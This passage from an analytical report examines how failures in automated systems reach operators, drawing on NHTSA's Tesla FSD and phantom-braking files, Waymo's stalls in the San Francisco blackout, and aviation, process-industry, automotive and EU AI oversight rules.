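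In at least five of the seven cases, the same kind of failure had occurred earlier without a disaster. The Metro had near-collisions in 2005, Comair's aircraft type had six earlier upsets in ice, Lion Air had a similar failure on a flight the day before, and the Saudi plant had its first shutdown. Boeing had reviewed two cases in 2004 in which a false altimeter reading put the autothrottle into landing mode too high up. It ran simulator tests and concluded that pilots had enough warning to recover. Engineers and managers with months to act were often best placed to prevent these accidents, and they needed different information from what a pilot or train operator needs in an emergency.

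### Selection bias and hindsight

Accident files cannot show how dangerous hidden faults are compared with visible ones, because a hidden fault that a backup handles safely leaves no accident report. Suppose an airline's aircraft have 8,000 hidden faults and 2,000 visible ones, and that four of the hidden faults and two of the visible ones end in accidents. Hidden faults would then account for two-thirds of the accident reports, even though only one in 2,000 of them led to an accident, compared with one in 1,000 visible faults. Even these rates would not show whether hiding a fault makes it less dangerous, because designers may choose to hide only the faults they expect to be harmless.

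The Turkish Airlines investigation gives an idea of how many failures go unreported. Two other flights had similar altimeter problems shortly before the accident, but the pilots did not report them because the fault did not recur on the return flight and nobody could reproduce it on the ground. The airline's safety department received 550 reports from cockpit crews in 2008, and none mentioned the radio altimeter. The Dutch Safety Board found several times as many false readings in recorded flight data from other airlines as pilots had reported.

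These missing reports affected Boeing's assessment of the risk, which its engineers based partly on report counts. The company was receiving about 13,000 technical reports a year on this family of 737s, and very few concerned altimeter faults that affected the automatic flight system. Silent failures are especially likely to be missing from such counts, since people cannot report what they do not notice and seldom report a problem that went away by itself.

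Hindsight distorts the evidence in another way. Dekker distinguishes data that were available, meaning physically present in the cockpit, from data that were observable to people with other tasks, goals and expectations. After an accident, investigators know which reading mattered. The Turkish crew had to notice a displayed word that did not change, a falling speed and a rising nose while hearing radio calls to other aircraft, finishing a checklist and teaching a trainee.

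The alarms in Washington are another example. At its usual rate, the control centre would have received about 5,700 track-circuit alarms in the five days before the collision. Anyone who knows where the trains collided can pick out the alarms from that block and call them a warning, but the controllers would have needed a way to tell them from the rest beforehand.

Hindsight can also make a proposed remedy look better than it is. A designer who knows about the −8 feet reading can invent an alert that would have caught it, but the same alert might sound on hundreds of flights where nothing was wrong. Accident reports seldom estimate how often such false alarms would occur. The Dutch Safety Board sensibly asked for the low-speed warning to be tested before it became compulsory.

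Counting causes across reports is also unreliable, because investigators follow different rules for naming them. The NTSB listed the faulty track circuit first in the probable cause of the Metro collision, while NERC refused on principle to name failed equipment as a cause of the blackout. A tally of "hidden equipment failures" would therefore include the collision and omit the blackout, though operators in both cases lacked information they needed.

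Early explanations are even weaker. Before the official findings, the Communications of the ACM article *Making Automation Work* suggested that wet leaves on the track might have caused the Metro crash, but the NTSB found that the weather had been clear and dry.

Routine operating records are better for comparing designs because they include the faults that ended safely. The Metro's computers had stored years of data on which circuits detected which trains, and the transit authority already had software that could search the data for trains the circuits had missed. After the collision, its engineers began running an improved version of the software twice a day.

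## Failures of AI-enabled systems in use

Millions of cars now have learned driving systems and send trip data to their manufacturers, but most of this data is private, so much of what outsiders can study comes from regulators' files. Two sets of files are especially useful because they concern opposite problems. Tesla's driver-assistance cars kept going when camera visibility was poor, while Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and waited for human help.

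### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also added a degradation detection system, meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. The American road-safety regulator is now investigating whether that system works.

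NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after receiving four crash reports. It closed the first stage in March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By then it had identified nine crashes, in which one person was killed and another injured. The suspected defect is a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either missed common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA also revealed crashes in similar conditions in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

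A warning just before impact is of little use at highway speed. A car at 65 miles per hour covers 29 metres a second. If the driver takes 2 seconds to respond and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs

29 × 2 + 29² / (2 × 7) = 58 + 60 = 118 metres

to stop. That is about four seconds of travel, so a driver who gets less than four seconds' notice of a stationary car can't avoid it by braking. Thick fog may hide the car until it is much closer than 118 metres, in which case the warning has to come early enough for the driver to slow down before there is anything to see.

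The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, which suggests that it would have made no difference to the other six.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars and added six recent incidents for study. It extended its concern to the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated", though it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. An engineering analysis typically takes up to 18 months and is usually the last step before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to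 recall FSD*.

These documents show that the monitor failed in particular crashes, but not how often it fails. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many times it detected glare or fog in time and the driver took over without incident, because those cases produce no crash reports.

### A quieter warning

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter with 24 numbered requests, many of them about what drivers see and hear. One concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked why Tesla made the change and whether anyone tested its effect on drivers' ability to recognize that they needed to step in.

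The change appears to have made the failure less conspicuous. A driver looking out of the side window would miss a silent yellow message, and people in the chemical-plant experiment ignored about 70% of amber warnings. But Tesla may have had a good reason for the change. If the red alert often sounded on clear days, drivers could have learned to dismiss it, and a milder alert might have kept some credibility. NHTSA's next two requests cover figures that would help settle this. It asked how often two versions of the visibility software produced true and false positives and negatives. It also asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes made the software miss more real hazards.

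In the letter, NHTSA also asked how long the system takes to recognize an obscured view once it appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. If fog becomes visible eight seconds before a hazard and the software needs five seconds to recognize it and alert the driver, the driver has three seconds left, less than the four seconds in the braking example.

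For each crash, NHTSA wants the number of visibility alerts, sorted into those the driver could see, those the driver could both see and hear, and those not addressed to the driver. Any alert in the last group would mean that the car had detected the problem without alerting the driver. The failure would then be one of communication rather than detection, which is usually easier to fix.

Drivers' expectations matter too. According to NHTSA, the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to avoid the hazard themselves. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether they are accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight that it "can operate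 in all conditions". Tesla does state in a footnote on its website that drivers must actively supervise the system. The Toronto drivers could partly make up for a missing alert because they knew where the automation was likely to fail, but a driver who believes Musk's statement would lack that knowledge.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to complete eight of them, including those on individual crashes, driver alerts in general and false detections. The answer about the colour and the chime was still due on 12 August. The answers may never become public. In an earlier round, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that Tesla had requested confidentiality for an entire response, so there was no public version.

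### What stopping costs

A car that can't detect its surroundings could slow down or stop. NHTSA's files on Tesla give some idea of what happens when cars do this unnecessarily.

In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating "phantom braking" in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, after owners complained that the cars braked on open roads while automatic cruise control was on. It closed the investigation in *Unexpected Brake Activation*, dated 29 June 2026 (NHTSA, 2026; Quartz, 2026). After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents, or one for every 27 cars, and identified no collisions.

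A car typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely. If a car loses 15 miles per hour over two seconds while another follows one second behind at 65, the gap shrinks from 29 metres to about 22. If the first car then holds its lower speed, the driver behind still has more than three seconds before the cars touch, which is uncomfortable but manageable for someone paying attention.

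Complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Software changes that Tesla released in early 2022 to address the problem may explain much of the decline. But NHTSA noticed that complaints rose around recalls, news stories and the opening of its own investigation, so the counts partly reflect publicity. The agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, and stated that closing it did not rule out a defect.

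Needless braking is conspicuous because everyone in the car feels it, and the driver can easily correct it. When the software misses a patch of glare, the failure is harder to notice and correct. As a result, manufacturers get a lopsided view of their errors. A company that tuned its software by counting complaints would probably make it less cautious, because it would have 25,900 reports of braking too readily and only nine known crashes in which the software failed to recognize poor visibility. The two counts cover different cars, years and conditions, so they can't be turned into a ratio of risks, but they illustrate why the letter's question about false detections is important.

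Stopping completely in a live freeway lane is far more dangerous than slowing briefly. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how two Tesla drivers died in October 2025 after their cars stopped in live freeway lanes and other vehicles hit the cars. On 6 October, on Interstate 4 in Florida, a lorry clipped a stationary Model 3 and pushed it into a second lorry. On 31 October, just after 3 a.m., a pickup truck rear-ended another stationary Model 3 on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. In both cases Tesla told NHTSA that driver assistance was "verified engaged" and that the car's speed was zero.

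The evidence doesn't support calling these stops fail-safe responses that went wrong. Tesla redacted the narrative of each crash, the software version, and whether the road was one the system was designed for. In the Florida crash, the Highway Patrol did not know why the car had stopped. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* calls phantom braking the obvious suspect but concedes that the driver could have had a medical emergency, with the system holding the car in place. If the driver had collapsed, stopping may have been what the designers intended, and the question would be why the car stopped in a traffic lane. If the system braked for something that wasn't there, the cause was an ordinary false detection with an unusually bad result.

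Electrek openly criticizes Tesla's secrecy, but its identification of the Florida crash looks sound. Tesla did not redact the city, car model, month or time in its filing, and the time matched the police account to within minutes. The match establishes that driver assistance was engaged, but it does not establish that driver assistance caused the stop.

A freeway lane is a poor safe state for an automated car, whatever made it stop. The driver of an approaching car needs roughly 118 metres to stop from 65 miles per hour, and a loaded lorry needs more. Stopping in the lane may still be the least bad option when the automated car cannot determine what is around it. Pulling onto the shoulder would be much better, but the car's perception must still work well enough for it to change lanes.

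### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits at the junction until it gets an answer.

This arrangement is a sensible fail-safe for one car at one broken traffic light. In answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) wrote that some signals were dark from noon but that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume, and replies took longer. Some cars sat at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking cars or calling them back to its depots.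 It had already been doing some of this since 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power.

Simple queueing arithmetic, here with invented numbers, explains the overload. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so they can handle 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, cars wait very little. If requests exceed capacity by just a quarter, reaching 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait seven and a half minutes. A real queue would grow more slowly as it lengthened, because a car stuck at one junction can't send a request from the next.

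Waymo presumably set its staffing levels on the assumption that cars would run into difficulty at different times, but the power cut made hundreds of them uncertain at once. Each car was still following a cautious rule, but dozens of stopped taxis can block an ambulance, whereas one would delay only a few people.

The scale of the problem is hard to determine. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point and logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the Commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo noted that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had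 happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings. That rate is decent for an individual car, but the stops still caused trouble across the city.

The stops were conspicuous. Videos showed taxis stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The city's mayor sent Waymo's chief executive five text messages in three hours naming places where robotaxis were blocking traffic, as Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* recounts. But most people who saw the stalled cars could not move them. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders took a car out of automatic mode and moved it. Its representative also told the Commission that stalled cars had obstructed first responders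 in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the scale of the disruption was concerning. Tesla, which competes with Waymo, used the episode to promote its own approach. In a filing to the same Commission, Tesla (2026) wrote that its driver-assistance taxis completed every ride that day. Each of those taxis has a human driver, which is expensive but means that a power cut can't create a queue for help. Tesla also wrote that Waymo had "conceded" that requests exceeded its remote staff's capacity. Waymo itself had said, less bluntly, that volumes were well above typical and responses were slower.

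Waymo made two main changes. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase, so managers can step in sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer confirmation requests.

The alert makes a fleet-wide problem conspicuous to people who can act on it. On 20 December, the rise in requests was alarming even though no single request was. An alert on that rise might have given managers more time before the service became overloaded. A dashboard showing only individual cars would have hidden the rise, much as a display of the chlorine level hides the falling dose.

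The safety of the blackout marking is less certain. Waymo said it adopted the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and it now wants cars to cross dark junctions more decisively. Whether that is safe depends on how often remote workers stopped a car from making a mistake. If they did so in one request in 100,000, the checks mostly caused delay, but if it was one in 500, removing them during a blackout, when junctions are most chaotic, could be worse than the traffic jams. Waymo did not give the figure in its public account of the outage.

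### Missing denominators

Both companies' critics and defenders quote raw counts, and raw counts are weak evidence without a measure of how much driving produced them.

| Case | Reports | Known harm | What a rate would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD in poor visibility | 9 crashes | 1 death, 1 injury | Miles driven on FSD in glare, fog or dust |
| Phantom braking | About 25,900 incidents | No collisions identified | Miles driven with the system on |
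| Waymo in the power cut | 1,593 long stops | Congestion, some obstruction of first responders | Stops at dark signals, and stops on a normal day |
| Tesla's Smart Summon | 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes | Minor property damage | Exact number of sessions |

For the poor-visibility crashes, NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. Those figures will help, but NHTSA did not ask Tesla to separate miles driven in fog from miles driven in clear conditions. A fair comparison with human drivers would require that breakdown and the human crash rate in the same fog.

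Smart Summon, which lets owners call a parked car to them, is the case that comes closest to having a count of how often the system was used. Electrek reports that NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2026 after comparing the 159 incidents with "millions of sessions". If that means at least two million, there was at most about one known incident per 12,600 sessions. NHTSA found no injuries and judged that Tesla's software updates had dealt with the problem. Even a rough count of sessions makes that judgement easier to assess than anything in the fog case.

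### Redaction and poor logging

By Electrek's count, Tesla redacts the same three fields in 99.9% of its crash reports. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), which covered data on 22 incidents, Tesla argued that publication would harm it competitively by revealing how its software works, what data its cars capture and how it investigates incidents. A federal judge largely accepted such reasoning in a case brought by The Washington Post. According to *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026), the judge held that crash narratives and version data qualify as confidential, but that NHTSA had not shown what harm would come from releasing data on the conditions the system is designed for.

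Data on whether a crash happened inside or outside the system's intended conditions could be especially informative, because outsiders could use them to begin separating software failures from failures to stop drivers using the system outside those conditions. Outsiders also need to know the software version to check whether an update reduced a particular kind of crash.

Secrecy extends beyond Tesla and America. Popa reports that the Dutch regulator, which approved FSD in April 2026, sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. At a hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo said its stoppage figures were confidential, but it published them voluntarily three weeks later. A commentary from Stanford CIS had already urged the company to disclose much more about its incidents. Journalists fill some of the gaps. For example, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson,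 2026) reported further deaths in November. But journalists look for fatal crashes, so their cases can't show how the system behaves in ordinary use.

Unlike redaction, poor logging can leave even the regulator without the data. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented the company from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period it is studying.

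Even the manufacturer can miss silent failures when it searches its logs. Suppose 100 crashes happen in fog and the visibility monitor recognizes the fog in 30 of them. An engineer who searches the logs for crashes marked "reduced visibility" will find only those 30, because the 70 in which the monitor failed carry no mark. The monitor will therefore seem to have worked every time. NHTSA's July letter guards against this by also counting crashes in which a later analysis found poor visibility or a consumer alleged it. Those methods will still miss some crashes, since someone has to look at the video or make a complaint, but they don't depend on the monitor.

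### Slow failures that trigger no report

Slow drift is harder to find in crash reports than sudden failures caused by glare or a power cut. American carmakers must report certain crashes if driver assistance was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact, but a camera that gets slightly worse every month produces nothing to report until it contributes to a crash. By then, the crash may look like the result of a sudden failure.

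In the Tesla material, condensation is the failure most like drift. Electrek's article on the March upgrade reports that moisture can collect between a camera's lens and its outer cover in cold or humid weather, and that FSD sometimes keeps running without detecting it. The article doesn't give a frequency. If the problem is common, it would test the monitor better than fog on the road, because the driver can see fog but can't see that a camera has misted up.

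Power stations, water works and factories have the same reporting problem. When technicians find that a learned estimator has drifted, they recalibrate it, and the evidence stays in a maintenance log. A low number of public incidents would therefore be very weak evidence that such components rarely drift. Calibration records would give a much better estimate of how often they do, particularly if the records included the size of each correction and the time since the last one.

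Automated insulin delivery has a similar difficulty, and the patient is part of the control loop. A sensor under the skin estimates the patient's glucose every few minutes, and a controller uses the estimate to set the insulin pump's dose. Some controllers adapt to the patient and others follow fixed formulas, but either kind can set the wrong dose if the sensor reading is wrong.

Suppose a glucose sensor has drifted and reads 40 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) too high. As at the water works, the controller holds the displayed value at its target, here 110, while the true level is 70, the usual threshold for low blood sugar. An alarm set for a displayed 70 will not sound until the true level is 30, low enough to cause a seizure or unconsciousness. If the sensor instead reads 40 too low, a pump that suspends insulin at a displayed 70 will do so at a true level of 110, which is normal. Suspending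 insulin is the safe response to a real low, but if a false low persists, the patient's glucose climbs while the displayed value makes the suspension look correct.

A glucose monitor with an accurate sensor is still dangerous if its speaker is broken. It detects low blood sugar, but a sleeping patient hears no alarm, much like the operators in the Ohio control room. A routine sound test would expose a dead speaker, and a finger-prick blood test would expose a drifting sensor, so the patient would have a fault to report. Without these checks, a patient who feels unwell may blame a meal, exercise or an infection, and the manufacturer may never hear about the faulty sensor.

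## What standards and regulators require operators to be told

Aviation, the process industries and carmakers all have rules, often written after accidents, on which failures operators must be told about. The rules reflect what regulators and engineers concluded from experience. They are weaker evidence than an experiment, because an industry that adopts a rule usually changes many other things around the same time. A company can also comply with a rule without making anything safer.

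*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) uses ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI, to illustrate the second problem. Passing an audit against this standard does not certify that any particular machine is safe. In an audit of a fictional fleet of autonomous vehicles, 89.9% of the entries conformed to the standard, but only 34.3% of those reached the highest level of assurance. Other reasonable definitions of that level gave between 22% and 46%. Because the fleet is fictional, these figures only illustrate how far compliance and assurance can differ.

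Rules can also fail to address a known danger for decades. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA acknowledged that its existing rules, whose criteria dated from 1970, did not prevent it from certifying an airliner in which a hidden failure could combine with a second failure to cause a catastrophe.

### What pilots must be told

US rules for new airliner designs require that the crew receive information about unsafe system conditions in time to correct the problem. A condition counts as unsafe if it would cause or significantly contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome unless the crew noticed and dealt with it. Before 2024, the FAA required "warning information", but the rule now requires only "information". The FAA's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, accepts an alert, another dedicated display or the aircraft's own behaviour, such as the shaking that precedes a stall.

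A separate rule, § 25.1322, ranks alerts by how soon the crew must know and act.

| Rank | Crew must know | Crew must act | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Soon afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Yes | Possibly, later | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example a light and a sound. By that standard, a yellow message without a chime, like the one NHTSA asked Tesla about, would not qualify as a caution.

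Under the guidance, a warning should also come while the aircraft and crew can still prevent the catastrophe. The Comair autopilot, which disconnected when the bank had passed 45 degrees, would have had trouble meeting this requirement. The 2024 rule also requires new aircraft to show when the main flight controls are close to their limits. This is part of what Norman wanted from automation, although his imaginary first officer would have spoken up well before that point.

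The FAA expects aircraft to alert pilots even to a failure that has not changed how the aircraft flies, if they need to take a precaution such as landing early in case a second part fails. Aircraft structures normally have to withstand 1.5 times the highest load expected in service. Some aircraft use automatic systems to reduce these loads. If a failure in such a system lowers this safety factor below 1.25, the crew must be told, even if the structure is undamaged.

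Many manufacturers combine these rules with a practice called the dark cockpit, in which the lights on the overhead panel stay off when everything is normal, so any light that comes on is worth looking at. But a failed light also stays off, so pilots test the lights before flight. The FAA treats the loss of an indication as a failure and classes it as "major" unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. FirstEnergy's control room had no such protection when its alarm program stalled in 2003.

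A dark cockpit can still show slow changes. On Airbus airliners, when certain measurements leave their normal range but have not reached a warning level, the relevant system page appears on a screen and the value pulses. This draws attention to the trend without sounding an alarm. At the water works, the dose would be the value to monitor this way.

The FAA also allows designers to hold back an alert when it could do more harm than good, for instance during take-off.

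The guidance is weakest in its assumptions about pilots. Manufacturers have to check, with help from pilots and human-factors specialists, that crews will recognize each indication and have time to respond. If the indication seems recognizable and the workload reasonable, manufacturers can assume in the safety analysis that the crew will respond correctly, because the FAA considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of crew error. Boeing made an assumption of this kind about the 737 MAX. Such assumptions may be unavoidable, but they make the very small probabilities in a safety analysis depend on an unquantified judgement about how crews will behave.

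### The 2024 limits on hidden failures

The FAA calls a latent failure "significant" if it could combine with other failures or events to produce a hazardous or catastrophic result. Manufacturers must eliminate such failures where practical, usually by adding a monitor that reveals them. Otherwise, they must minimize how long the failures stay hidden.

Stricter conditions apply when two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that

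1. adding more fault tolerance is impractical;
2. once the hidden failure has happened, the remaining chance of catastrophe is still "remote", meaning that it might happen a few times across a fleet but probably never to a given aircraft;
3. the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The overall risk must also be extremely improbable, which the guidance puts at one in a billion per flight hour. If the hidden failure has a probability of 1/1,000, the second part may therefore fail no more than once in a million hours:

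1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000.

If the second part fails once in 100,000 hours, the limit for the hidden failure tightens to 1 in 10,000.

The guidance calculates the probability of a hidden failure by multiplying its rate by the longest time it can stay hidden. The analyser behind the water works' trip had a failure rate of 0.00001 per hour and a yearly test, so the product is 0.088, or 88 times the 1-in-1,000 limit. To meet the limit, the plant would have to test the analyser every 100 hours, or about every four days. If self-tests revealed 90% of the failures, testing every six weeks would be enough. The comparison shows how much a yearly test relies on the analyser not failing between tests, although water works do not have to meet aviation limits and most would find a full test every four days excessive.

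The FAA originally proposed the 1-in-1,000 limit for every significant latent failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply no matter how many other failures had to happen first. The agency agreed and moved the general limit into its guidance as one acceptable way to comply. It also exempted any system that would still meet the main safety targets if the latent failure had already happened. Designers in other industries could use that test, because it requires no estimate of how long the failure stays hidden.

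The FAA discourages periodic checks where a practical and reliable monitor could do the same job, but it relies on them for wear, which is gradual. After Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed in 2000 because the threads of a worn nut in its tail had stripped, the NTSB asked the FAA to make sure that wear would not be catastrophic. Under the 2024 rule, manufacturers must list as mandatory the inspections that their safety analysis depends on. Mechanics, rather than pilots, check for thread wear by measuring it at fixed intervals.

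### When a plant may sound an alarm

The process industries start from the operator's workload. The main standards, ISA-18.2 in America and IEC 62682 internationally, require an alarm to indicate an abnormal condition that needs a timely response from the operator. Messages that need no response may be useful, but they don't count as alarms. For each proposed alarm, the plant's staff record the likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, what the operator should do and how long the operator has. They set the alarm's priority based on the consequence and the time available.

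The standards also recommend limits on how many alarms one operator receives.

| Measure | Recommended figure |
|---|---|
| Average rate that is very likely acceptable | About 1 every 10 minutes |
| Highest average rate an operator can manage | About 2 every 10 minutes |
| Start of an alarm flood | More than 10 in 10 minutes |
| Share of alarms at low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% |

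At Milford Haven, the two operators each received the equivalent of 125 alarms in ten minutes. The Washington Metro's control centre received about eight track-circuit alarms every ten minutes, all week. It would have needed four people handling only these alarms to stay within the manageable rate.

The limits on alarm rates are averages, based mainly on what plants found workable. An operator who gets two alarms every ten minutes is overloaded if each takes fifteen minutes to handle. The requirement that every alarm need a response is more useful than the limits, because someone must then specify what the operator should do. "Estimator 2 disagrees with estimators 1 and 3" should not be an alarm if the only response is to call maintenance in the morning.

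But the test can also exclude early signs of drift. On day 5 the drift requires no urgent action from the operator, so it does not qualify as an alarm, and a plant with no other channel for such messages may not report it at all.

### Cars: latent faults and the limits of automation

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, sets targets for the share of faults that may stay hidden. It calls a fault latent if it could cause harm only in combination with another fault, and if neither a safety mechanism detects it nor the driver perceives it within a set time. The targets depend on the hazard, which the standard grades from A to D. Unexpected loss of headlamps, for example, scored C. The targets exclude faults that are dangerous on their own. Of the rest, weighted by how often each occurs, at least 60% should not be latent for level B, 80% for C and 90% for D.

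The 90% figure matches the self-test coverage that cut the risk tenfold at the water works. Faults the driver perceives also earn credit under the definition, which is generous given the simulator experiments. That credit may be justified for a fault that changes how the brakes feel, but probably not for one signalled only by a small dashboard symbol.

These targets cover random hardware faults. A different standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that are inadequate even when nothing has broken, such as a camera system that misreads fog. Drift can be hard to assign to either category. A lens cover that yellows over five years is a slow hardware fault, but it also makes the perception system less adequate for the road.

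Two United Nations regulations specify what a car must do when its automation reaches a limit. The United States doesn't apply them, so they don't affect NHTSA's Tesla investigation, but they show what other countries require.

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself and the driver may look away. When the system reaches its limits, it must ask the driver to take over, and it must keep driving in the meantime. The request must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver hasn't responded after ten seconds, the car may begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which it slows down with its hazard lights on and normally stops. The car may begin the manoeuvre sooner after a severe failure.

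At 130 kilometres per hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. It then needs another 163 metres to stop at the regulation's normal limit of 4 metres per second squared. The system must therefore remain able to drive for about half a kilometre after it detects that it has reached its limit. A system that just shut off and sounded a chime would not comply, even though its failure would be conspicuous.

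Regulation 157 is also one of the few rules here that deal with slow deterioration. When manufacturers seek approval, they must provide evidence that wear and ageing will not reduce the sensors' performance below the required minimum during the vehicle's life. But the driver of a ten-year-old car has no equivalent information about its sensors' current performance.

Regulation 171 covers systems like Tesla's, in which the driver has to supervise throughout. The car must therefore check that the driver is paying attention and repeat its warnings more forcefully if not. If the driver never responds, the car should bring itself to a stop. The car must also notify the driver when it detects that it has reached the system's limits. This requirement doesn't solve the problem in NHTSA's files, because a car that fails to recognize glare won't detect that it has reached a limit.

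### Rules and guidance for AI

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (3 December 2025) is the most relevant guidance for a water works. In it, nine security agencies from seven countries give owners of critical infrastructure voluntary advice on using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical plants.

The agencies name model drift as a risk. They advise owners to set safe operating bounds so that drift can be detected, to log the AI's inputs and outputs, and to decide in advance when the plant should revert to conventional automation or manual control. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators know. They also advise training staff to check the AI against other sensors and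 their own senses. Finally, they advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with how often real faults occur, which is the base-rate calculation that found only one warning in 54 to be true.

This advice is sensible, but some of the recommended measures would miss the estimator's drift. In the agencies' worked example, a system predicts when a generator will need maintenance, and statistical checks flag unusual predictions. The same checks would find nothing unusual in the chlorine estimate. The agencies also recommend continuously updating models with new plant data, which can mask a failing sensor just as self-recalibration can. Their advice to use alternative sensors would protect this plant, but they give no figure for how often to consult those sensors or how large a disagreement should trigger the fallback.

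Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that AI is entering American infrastructure faster than anyone is safeguarding it. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities connected their systems to the internet and acquired security problems they still have. They mainly recommend building in resilience now, using established practice for introducing risky technology, before changing course becomes too expensive. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for a person to step in. This could undermine manual fallbacks, since a plan for a technician to set the chlorine dose by hand is of little use if the company no longer employs one who can.

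The European Union has made some of these duties law. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, or in managing road traffic. The Act allows full automation but requires designs that people can oversee. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system, override it and stop it in a safe state. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life and to resist errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.

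Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for infrastructure. The EU has since moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Cars and aircraft remain mainly under their own safety laws.

The chlorine estimator might not count as a safety component. It fits the Act's definition, which includes components whose failure endangers health. But an explanatory recital describes safety components of infrastructure as ones that protect it without being necessary for it to function, and the plant cannot set its chlorine dose without the estimator. A water company could argue that the Act covers a learned leak alarm but not the learned component that doses the water, which would be a perverse result.

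The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires that safety functions with self-evolving behaviour not take a machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and that the machine record data on its safety-related decisions. Autonomous mobile machines, such as the warehouse robot with the out-of-date map, must have a supervisory function that alerts a remote person to dangerous situations and lets that person stop the machine or move it to a safe position, but this function also can report only the dangers the machine detects.

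### Five criteria the rules share

The industries use different words, but much the same five considerations decide who hears about a failure.

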